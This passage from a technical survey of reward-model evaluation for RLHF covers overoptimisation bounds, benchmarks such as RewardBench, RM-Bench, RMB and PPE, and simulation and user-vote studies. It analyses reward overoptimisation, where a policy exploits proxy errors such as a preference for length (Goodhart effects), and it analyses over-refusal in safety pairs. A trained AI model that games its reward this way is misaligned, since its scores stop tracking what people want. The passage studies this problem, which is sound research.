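| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 97% | −0.95 |

Every row uses the same reward model, so its test accuracy would be the same too. Mild optimisation with it helps a great deal, but strong optimisation is disastrous.

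Low average error on the test data guarantees low regret if optimisation cannot make any answer much more likely than it was in that data. Suppose the average error is ε and no policy that optimisation can reach makes any answer more than K times as likely. The average error on any such policy's answers is then at most Kε. The reward model can overrate the policy it favours by at most Kε and underrate the best available policy by at most Kε, so the regret is at most 2Kε.

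For best-of-N drawn from the policy that supplied the test answers, K is at most N, because an answer can win only if it is among the N draws. The regret of best-of-16 in the example is therefore at most 2 × 16 × 0.003, or 0.096 (the actual figure is 0.03). With a KL penalty, K can be as large as e^(score range/β). The scores here run from 0 to 2, so with β = 0.1 that is e^20, or nearly 500 million, which makes the guarantee useless. A developer who plans to optimize heavily needs test answers like those the trained policy will write, which don't exist until after training.

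### The first RewardBench

Since RLHF supplies only preference pairs, developers kept measuring accuracy. Before 2024 they mostly used test sets left over from earlier projects, where disagreement among labellers limited accuracy to 60–70 per cent. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) replaced these with 2,985 prompts in four categories, each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer.

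| Category | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Slightly worse, or a fluent reply to a different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a reference solution in maths | Code with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

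The team took most prompts and answers from existing tests, formed the pairs semi-automatically and checked them by hand. They wanted each preference to have a verifiable reason, such as a factual error, so that a good reward model could in principle get every pair right. They also tried to keep chosen answers no longer than rejected ones, so that favoring longer answers would not raise a model's score. The overall score averages the four categories with the older test sets, which get half weight because they are noisy.

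The detailed results showed faults that an overall score hides. Starling-RM-34B got 92 per cent of the hard pairs from one chat test right, but only 31 per cent, well below chance, when the rejected answer was a good reply to a similar but different question. On safety, UltraRM-13b scored a helpful reply above a refusal for 95 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming, but scored the refusal higher for only 18 per cent of the dangerous ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite fault, scoring the helpful reply higher for only 42 per cent of the harmless prompts and the refusal higher for 93 per cent of the dangerous ones.

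Lambert and colleagues listed the link between scores and downstream training as an unresolved question and did not claim that a higher score would produce a better policy. They called measuring the link "a crucial next step" and reported that experiments with best-of-N and PPO had begun.

### Subtler errors and longer lists

When a strong model writes the chosen answer and a weak one the rejected answer, a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. To avoid this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o for both answers, except on harmful requests, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful reply. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into a correct answer, and human annotators checked the result. For maths and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong answer.

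In one example, a reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and a version with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" 4.47. A longer version with the same error got 4.66.

To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues wrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine accuracies per domain. "Hard" accuracy is the average for the three comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and "easy" accuracy is the average for the three in which the right answer does. The best reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89 per cent on easy comparisons, 75 per cent when the styles matched, and 47 per cent on hard ones. Its hard accuracy in maths was 28 per cent.

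Hard accuracy can mislead on its own, because a reward model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100 per cent. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy among the top twenty, 69 per cent, but scored only 58 per cent on easy comparisons, which suggests that it favours plain answers.

Liu and colleagues also checked their test against PPO, using four reward models trained on different preference data and a policy trained on each. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.55 between accuracy on their test and downstream performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The evidence is weak, although they call the correlation strong in the abstract. The reported p-value of 0.07 fits about twelve data points, so they probably counted each reward model three times, once each for maths, code and safety. With four independent points, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of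 0.45. They also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but same-style accuracy for code, and some of their test's safety prompts came from XSTest, one of the two benchmarks they used to measure the policies' safety.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) broadened the prompts and changed the task. It used about 3,200 real user requests in 49 scenarios. Fourteen language models answered them, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 against features it had listed for that request. This produced more than 18,000 pairs of answers. The benchmark left out pairs whose ratings differed by 2.5 or more because they would have been too easy.

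They also built lists with one winner and at least two losers. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser, as it must to pick the best of several answers. If it gets 80 per cent of pairs right and its errors are independent, it passes 64 per cent of lists with two losers and 51 per cent with three. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging harmlessness, got 66 per cent of pairs right and passed 30 per cent of lists.

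To check RMB, Zhou and colleagues used reward models to choose among five answers and graded the choices with other benchmarks. RMB's rankings of the reward models agreed with these results better than RewardBench's did, and RMB's lists of answers generally did better than its pairs. Zhou and colleagues did not test PPO, which they considered slow and unstable, so their evidence covers only a very mild form of optimisation.

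Different benchmarks can lead a developer to choose different reward models. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B led the open models on RewardBench with 89.0, compared with 81.6 for Eurus-RM-7b and 81.4 for Starling-RM-34B. On RMB, it scored 0.65, below Eurus-RM-7b at 0.68 and Starling-RM-34B at 0.71.

### Weaknesses of accuracy tests

Wrong labels cap measured accuracy and shrink the differences between reward models. If a share *q* of labels is right and errors are independent, a reward model with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.75, a perfect reward model scores 75 per cent, while true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent become 70 and 65. A developer needs about four times as many pairs to detect a gap half as large.

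The noise in the newer labels is hard to estimate. Zhou and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 200 pairs from RMB and RewardBench. The annotators agreed with RMB's labels on about 75 per cent of the helpfulness pairs and 78 per cent of the harmlessness pairs, and with RewardBench's on about 75 and 89 per cent, respectively. Some of the disagreement may come from annotators missing real errors. But RMB's labels also reflect GPT-4's preferences, which may be one reason the closely related GPT-4o ranked first on RMB's leaderboard.

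Reward models may have been trained on a test's reused prompts, a risk that Lambert and colleagues acknowledged. The same prompts may also appear in the benchmarks used to grade the policy, as happened with XSTest in Liu and colleagues' check. The test then appears to predict the policy's results better than it would with new prompts.

Artificial errors may also differ from the ones a policy makes. In many of RewardBench's code pairs, the buggy solution differs from the correct one by only one or two tokens (short pieces of text). A reward model that spots such bugs may still overrate a long, plausible solution built on the wrong idea. In maths, RewardBench compares reference solutions with model-written ones, so differences in format can reveal which is correct. A later test, RewardMATH, was designed to correct this weakness.

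Finally, the top scores are close together. RewardBench's eleven highest-ranked open models scored between 96.6 and 99.4 per cent on Chat, making between 2 and 12 mistakes in 358 pairs, so a few debatable labels could change their order.

The first RewardBench is now much less useful for choosing among strong reward models. Frick and colleagues found that its scores correlated negatively with users' votes. In June 2025, Malik and colleagues, including several of the benchmark's creators, published a successor, RewardBench 2, with new tests based on new human prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original. The original still works as a quick check for gross faults, such as preferring a refusal to almost any answer.

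## Whether accuracy predicts the trained model: simulation studies (2024)

Accuracy tests multiplied in 2024, but there was little evidence that reward models that scored higher on them trained better policies. Liu and colleagues' check with PPO, for example, covered only four reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link on a larger scale. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model in place of human judgement, so they could measure gold reward without labellers.

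### Ten reward models and ninety comparisons

Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets into a set of 112,400 pairs and made ten versions of it. In each version they flipped a different share of the labels, so that the rejected answer became the chosen one. The flips overlapped, so a version with 10 per cent flipped and one with 15 per cent would disagree on only 5 per cent of the pairs. They trained one reward model on each version, starting each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters.

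Each of the ten reward models served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. The researchers had to optimise the policy only ten times with each method, once against each reward model, because any of the ten could then score the results. They optimised the policy, which was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with best-of-1,280, which is about 6.2 nats from the starting policy, and with PPO without a KL penalty, using 2,733 prompts from RewardBench. A proxy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs on which it preferred the same answer as the gold model.

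They measured the outcome with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

Here J is a policy's average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy has a gold reward of 0.2, optimising against the gold model raises it to 1.2, and optimising against the proxy raises it to 0.9. The ratio is 0.7/1.0, or 0.7.

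The name is misleading, because a value of 1 means no loss. A value of 0 means no gain over the starting policy, and a negative value means optimisation made the policy worse. Wen and colleagues call the ratio a measure of policy regret, and at one point they swap π and π* when describing it, but regret is 1 minus the ratio. The positive correlation they report between accuracy and regret therefore means that policies lose less with more accurate reward models.

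### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.656 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 0.640 | 0.610 | 0.465 | 0.517 |

The last column most closely matches a developer's decision. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues took the most accurate proxy and recorded its policy's rank among the nine. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3, and so on. Picking a proxy at random would average 0.31, and always picking the second best would give 0.5. Picking by accuracy therefore did much better than picking at random, but it often missed the best proxy. Each figure in that column averages only ten picks, one per gold model.

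Reward models with similar accuracy also produced policies of quite different quality. With a Pearson correlation of 0.75, predicting the outcome from accuracy gives errors about two-thirds as large as predicting the average outcome for every reward model. With the PPO correlation of 0.64, the errors are about three-quarters as large.

Two reward models with equal accuracy can select very different answers. Suppose a prompt has seven answers, which form 21 pairs. Reward model A ranks the worst answer first and the other six in the right order, so it gets six pairs wrong. Reward model B ranks the top three answers correctly but reverses the bottom four, so it also gets six pairs wrong. Both have an accuracy of 71 per cent, but best-of-7 sampling returns the worst answer with A and the best answer with B.

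Wen and colleagues expected best-of-N to be more predictable than PPO because it moves the policy less. They also repeated the PPO experiment with KL penalties, which made accuracy better at predicting the overall ranking but worse at identifying the top of it. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 with 0.10. Over the same range, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38, not far above guessing.

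These numbers are fairly noisy. The main experiment used the same reward models without a penalty and had a Spearman correlation of 0.61, not 0.48, so a difference of 0.1 between two PPO correlations may mean little.

### Building a more predictive test

The correlation depended on which answers the test contained. Wen and colleagues sampled many answers per prompt, ranked them by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the chosen answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down, and best predicted PPO results when the chosen answer came from the top and the rejected one from the middle. They attribute the PPO result to training pushing the policy towards answers with higher gold scores, so that the proxy has to tell good answers from very good ones. Many benchmark pairs don't test this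 because they contrast a sound answer with a plainly faulty one.

Testing reward models on answers from the policy that the developer intends to train did not reliably improve predictions of the trained model's performance. When all the test answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Spearman correlation for best-of-N was 0.64, lower than with answers from Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B or Vicuna-7B, and lower than with RewardBench's own mixture. For PPO it was 0.65, the highest of the five, but the lead was within the noise. These answers came from the policy before optimisation, so the result may not hold for answers from a heavily optimised policy, on which a reward model is most likely to fail.

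Matching the prompts used to measure accuracy to those used downstream mattered more, at least for best-of-N. For each category of prompts, the table shows the Spearman correlation between the outcome and accuracy on the same category, then the highest correlation between that outcome and accuracy on any of the other four categories.

| Outcome measured on | Best-of-N, same category | Best-of-N, best other category | PPO, same category | PPO, best other category |
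|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (Chat Hard) | 0.35 | 0.61 (Safety) |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.66 (Safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (Safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (Safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (Safety) |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.34 (Chat Hard) | 0.15 | 0.31 (Safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (Chat Hard) | 0.53 | 0.52 (Chat Hard) |

A developer who wants to select maths answers with best-of-N needs to test reward models on maths prompts. With PPO, however, a reward model's accuracy on maths prompts barely predicted the policy's maths performance, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor for every category except code. Wen and colleagues suggest that the categories affect one another under PPO because a single policy learns from all of them at once.

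They also had GPT-4o replace a growing share of the test prompts with either paraphrases or new prompts of the same kind. Paraphrasing made little difference for best-of-N, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as the share rose. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also supports matching the test prompts to those used in training. In its experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts, and even correlated negatively with the policies' results.

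Accuracy also predicted the outcome better with more answers per prompt. Five answers form ten pairs, and accuracy over all ten had a Spearman correlation with the outcome of 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO, compared with 0.64 for both when each prompt had only two answers. Rank correlations computed within each set of five predicted the outcome slightly better still. Chatterjee's ξ, which sorts the answers by gold score and adds up the jumps in proxy rank from one answer to the next, had the highest correlations, 0.68 and 0.69. But ξ ignores direction, so a reward model that ranked every list backwards would score the same as a perfect one. Its lead over Kendall's coefficient was also well within the noise.

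Expected calibration error, which measures how far a reward model's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, barely predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

Longer lists of answers help partly because they add data. Wen and colleagues therefore fixed the total number of answers, and found that more answers per prompt still generally worked better than more prompts. As the test grew, this advantage shrank and the correlation levelled off.

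However, longer lists take people more work to label. Sorting five answers takes about seven pairwise comparisons, so the budget for 1,000 sorted lists would also pay for about 7,000 separate pairs. Wen and colleagues simulated labellers who made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that two answers whose gold scores differed by 0.5 would get the right label 73 per cent of the time. With a fixed number of comparisons, longer lists still helped for best-of-N, though the benefit faded quickly as the lists grew. For PPO they had no significant advantage. A developer who already has gold scores can use long lists without extra labelling, but one who pays for human labels and plans to run PPO has little reason to prefer them to pairs.

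### What accuracy would mean if errors were random noise

To see what accuracy ought to predict, Wen and colleagues returned to Gao and colleagues' simple case, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the gold score has variance σ_g² and the noise has variance σ_z², the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

s = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_z²).

Wen and colleagues call s the "degree of overoptimization", although here too a value of 1 is the ideal.

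The paper expresses accuracy as an integral, describes it as too complex to solve analytically, and computes it numerically. The integral has a closed form, which the paper does not give. For two random answers to one prompt, the difference in gold scores has variance 2σ_g², and the difference in proxy scores has variance 2(σ_g² + σ_z²). The noise is independent of the gold score, so the covariance of the two differences is 2σ_g². Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives a correlation of √s.

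The proxy ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. Draw the gold difference along one axis and the noise difference along the other, each divided by its standard deviation. The resulting point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs disagree only in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(√s), out of a full circle of 2π. The chance of an error is therefore arccos(√s)/π, and

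accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

Solving for s gives s = sin²(π(accuracy − 1/2)). Half of the proxy's gain is real at an accuracy of 75 per cent, but only a quarter is real at 66.7 per cent.

The same assumptions determine the normalised drop ratio for best-of-N. Suppose the best of N answers is, on average, m standard deviations above the mean on the score used to select it. Selecting by the gold model then raises gold reward by mσ_g. Selecting by the proxy raises the proxy score by m√(σ_g² + σ_z²). A share s of that increase is a gain in gold reward, so gold reward rises by mσ_g√s. The ratio is therefore √s, whatever the value of N.

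| Accuracy | Share of the proxy's gain that is real (s) | Normalised drop ratio, best-of-N (√s) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 66.7% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If errors were like this, accuracy would determine the outcome exactly, and a developer would need no other test. But the table applies only to pairs of random answers from the policy. A benchmark of pairs chosen to be easy or difficult would give a different accuracy for the same reward model.

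### Where the measured models departed from the noise model

Under best-of-N, some of the measured reward models had a ratio of gold gain to proxy gain well away from the one the predicted curve gives for their accuracy. Scaling could explain part of the mismatch. Wen and colleagues normalised the scores before taking the ratio, and if that gave gold and proxy scores the same spread, the expected ratio is √s, not s. At 75 per cent accuracy, that would be 0.71 instead of 0.5.

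The other departure, which scale can't explain, was a fall in gold reward. Independent normal noise should never cause this, and gold reward fell almost not at all when the reward model trained on unflipped labels served as gold. But when the model trained with 15 per cent of its labels flipped served as gold, gold reward declined noticeably under optimisation against nearly every proxy. Some gold–proxy pairs had similar accuracy in the two cases but still behaved differently.

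Wen and colleagues attribute this to forms of Goodhart's law that go beyond random noise. The law holds that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that weaker KL penalties lead to ever higher gold reward if gold reward has no upper limit and the error is independent of it and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. If extreme errors are common enough, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with no gain in gold reward.

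Extreme errors are probably not the main problem in current reward models. When Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, the scores were roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues were more doubtful that errors are independent of answer quality, an assumption that "seems to be violated in practice". For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on very long answers, which may also be among the worst. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a gold model trained on partly wrong labels may have scored answers in peculiar ways that the proxies could not reproduce.

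### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5 to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They took the questions from the QA-FEEDBACK dataset and the reward model design from the paper that introduced it, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues varied these models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps, and graded the finished policies with three other reward models.

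| Quality | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead the policy to overfit, while moderately accurate ones give more suitable rewards and keep training stable.

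The judges are the weakest part of this evidence. They were barely more accurate than the best reward models used in training, and the relevance judge was wrong in about 30% of cases. If a judge and the most accurate reward model made different mistakes, a low grade might reflect the judge's mistakes rather than the policy's. If they made the same mistakes, the policy trained with that reward model should have had an advantage, and its poor grade would suggest a problem in the PPO run. Human ratings could have helped settle which was the case. The 2023 study collected them for 200 questions and averaged its automatic scores over three training runs. Chen and colleagues relied on the judges and list a single random seed.

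With one seed, chance alone could easily produce something like a paradox. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in ten, and the best policy would usually come from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. The agreement across policy sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiments at all three sizes used the same kind of reward model, data and judges.

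Accuracy also had a different meaning here, because only the completeness reward model in the 2023 design learned from preference pairs. The relevance and factuality models label each sentence or part of a sentence as containing an error or not, and the policy earns a fixed reward or penalty for each. Such a model can become more accurate by spotting errors better or, if most sentences are correct, by becoming more lenient, and these two changes have very different effects on a policy.

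An answer can score high on one quality without being good. In the 2023 study, removing the relevance reward model from training made the average answer about three-quarters longer and raised the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.74, but halved the relevance score. A weak relevance model could therefore help a policy get a high completeness score.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit all the results either. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. The best policy had lower KL divergence for relevance, but higher for completeness and factuality, than the policy trained with the most accurate reward model.

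A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Accuracy does not measure everything that matters in training, and a less accurate reward model can train a better policy within a limited number of steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that this can happen, for instance, if the less accurate model's scores differ more among the answers that the policy actually writes. But in best-of-N, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best answer, so no less accurate model can beat it. In Wen and colleagues' PPO experiments, too, more accurate reward models generally trained better policies. Chen and colleagues' experiment does not give developers a good reason to prefer the less accurate of two reward models.

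### Whether label-flipped models resemble real candidates

Both studies varied accuracy artificially, by corrupting labels or cutting training short. A developer usually compares finished reward models that differ in base model and training data, and those models may fail in other ways.

Random flips mostly make a reward model less confident. If people prefer answer A to answer B 90 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of the labels are flipped, A wins in 66 per cent of the labels (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A is still ahead, so with unlimited data the reward model would rank the pair correctly, but the gap between the scores would shrink from 2.2 to about 0.7. The weaker signal also takes more data to learn.

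Experiments show the same pattern. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30 per cent of the labels in four preference datasets. The resulting reward models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their peak accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards one half. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that flipping 10 per cent of the labels reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when 16 per cent of labels were flipped for a small model, and when 33 per cent were flipped for a larger one.

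Real labelling errors are spread unevenly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a wrong label as dependent on the content and on how the two answers compare, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. When Wu flipped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal, whereas flipping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Two reward models trained with equal amounts of label noise can therefore differ greatly in quality, and a simulation that flips labels uniformly will not show this.

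Even uniform label flips produce partly systematic errors. As Wu flipped more labels, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels flipped. Best-of-64 selection with the half-flipped model did no better than a random choice, although the selected answers' scores kept rising as the number of answers grew.

In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the gold model, the proxies and the policy all came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the reward models were trained on the same pairs. A bias that a proxy shared with the gold model would not count as an error, so accuracy probably looks more predictive here than it would with human judges.

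Wen and colleagues also tested more realistic reward models. They trained one group on the same data, starting from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and then trained another ten on growing portions of the data. Accuracy was a much weaker predictor for the second group, and they suggest this may be because those reward models were so similar. For publicly available reward models, they compared RewardBench accuracy with the quality of best-of-32 answers on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4o graded. More accurate reward models generally chose better answers, but again some with similar accuracy gave different results. All of these checks used best-of-N, so the PPO correlations of about 0.6 come only from reward models that differed in their flipped labels.

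## Testing against real users' votes: Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024)

Wen and colleagues' simulations used a model in place of human judges, so they could not show whether people would like the resulting policies. Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), trained a policy with each of nine publicly available reward models, and compared the reward models' benchmark scores with real users' votes on the policies' answers.

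### Two kinds of test answers

The first part of PPE contains 16,038 pairs of answers that visitors to Chatbot Arena had voted on. Frick and colleagues started from 50,000 votes on 20 popular chat models, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept a random subset of the rest. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, and slightly over half are in English. Most of the 20 models had already been trained with RLHF, which the researchers expected to make their answers harder to tell apart.

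Accuracy on this part is the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which the reward model agrees with the voter. The other measures compare whole chat models. The reward model's choices give each of the 20 chat models a win rate, which determines its rank. Frick and colleagues computed the Spearman and Kendall correlations between this ranking and the users' ranking, and the Pearson correlation between the reward model's and the users' tables of head-to-head win rates. They added three measures of confidence, including separability, the share of chat-model pairs that a reward model can tell apart with statistical confidence.

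The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with only 66.6 per cent of the votes. A baseline that nearly always prefers the longer answer reached 59.8 per cent, ahead of three of the nine reward models in the training experiment. When voters preferred the shorter answer, the baseline agreed with them only 6 per cent of the time. A reward model can therefore get a middling score on these pairs by favouring longer answers.

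The second part uses answers that a program can check. Its prompts come from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). Four language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts where fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the answers were correct, partly because a rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess. This left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

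All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. The wrong answers are also the language model's own mistakes, unlike the bugs that researchers planted in some earlier tests.

A best-of-K curve shows, for every K from 1 to 32, how often the answer with the highest reward model score is correct among K answers drawn at random from the 32. Suppose there are only six answers, which the reward model ranks from best to worst in this order: wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong.

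| K | Chosen answer is correct | At least one of the K answers is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |

With two answers, the reward model does better than chance because it often rejects one of the bad answers at the bottom of its ranking. With all six, it always gives the highest score to the same wrong answer. Frick and colleagues summarise each curve by its highest point (60 per cent here), its score at the largest K (0 per cent), and its average squared error against the best available answer. Because each answer counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not, this error equals the average gap between the two columns, which is 0.525 here.

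They also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of incorrect answers that do, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Before computing it, Frick and colleagues rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1.

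In the example, each correct answer outscores two of the three wrong ones, so the area is 0.67. That looks respectable even though the reward model's end score is zero, because the area gives every answer equal weight, while best-of-K with a large K depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring answers.

Finally, Preference Proxy Evaluations measures accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, with five pairs per prompt. Reward models failed most clearly in programming, where the best-of-K curves of many of them fell as K grew. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program in only 44 per cent of pairs.

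### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular general-purpose reward models that did well on the first RewardBench, because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. They collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from the original pool of Arena votes, and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH that were not in the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each prompt.

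Each reward model then scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. All nine reward models used the same randomly drawn rank for a given prompt. Frick and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's 8,000 pairs, with the same settings for every copy.

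For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models. They cast 12,190 blind votes, and each model appeared in about 2,000 comparisons. Frick and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into Arena scores. On the usual Arena scale, a model that leads another by D points has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) against it.

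The table shows each policy's score, next to three of its reward model's results on PPE.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on human pairs | Accuracy on checkable pairs | Spearman correlation with users' ranking of 20 chat models | Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
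| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (the original model) | – | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
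| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The best policy scored 38 points higher than the original model, which gives it an expected win rate of about 55 per cent against that model. This is a useful gain for a small model, since Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with nearly nine times as many parameters, scored only 12 points more than the best policy, at 1228.

Four of the nine policies scored 2 to 6 points below the model they started from. Their intervals overlap the original model's, so training may not have made them worse, but nothing suggests that it helped. The size of the reward model also predicted the results poorly. The policy trained with the largest, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, scored lowest, and the one trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 31 points below the one trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward.

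Longer or more heavily formatted answers explain little of this. When Frick and colleagues refitted the scores with length and formatting as extra variables, the leading policy fell from 1216 to 1209, but the top five places did not change and the same four policies still scored below the original model.

### Which measures predicted the votes

Accuracy on the human pairs predicted the Arena scores best. The Spearman and Kendall correlations for ranking the 20 chat models had almost no relation to those scores. The extreme case is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which came closest to the users' ranking of chat models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. It had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it was among the worst.

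Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it checks each preference separately, while the rank correlations combine many preferences before making a comparison. In an extreme case, a reward model might identify which chat model wrote an answer and score it by that model's reputation alone. It could then rank all 20 chat models perfectly, but it could not choose among 16 answers from a single policy, which the training required it to do. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a blog post about the benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking finished models.

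The imaginary reward model would also do fairly well on accuracy, because the two answers in each human pair come from different chat models and the stronger one usually wins. The checkable answers avoid this problem, but measures based on them predicted the votes less well overall. Frick and colleagues attribute this to people not always preferring the correct answer. Maths was the most predictive of the five benchmarks. Accuracy on the maths pairs has a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with the Arena scores, compared with 0.60 for the average over all five benchmarks.

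Among the measures based on checkable answers, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve generally predicted downstream results better than the best-of-K measures did. Frick and colleagues think the best-of-K measures may be more useful for training methods that are more prone to over-optimisation than DPO.

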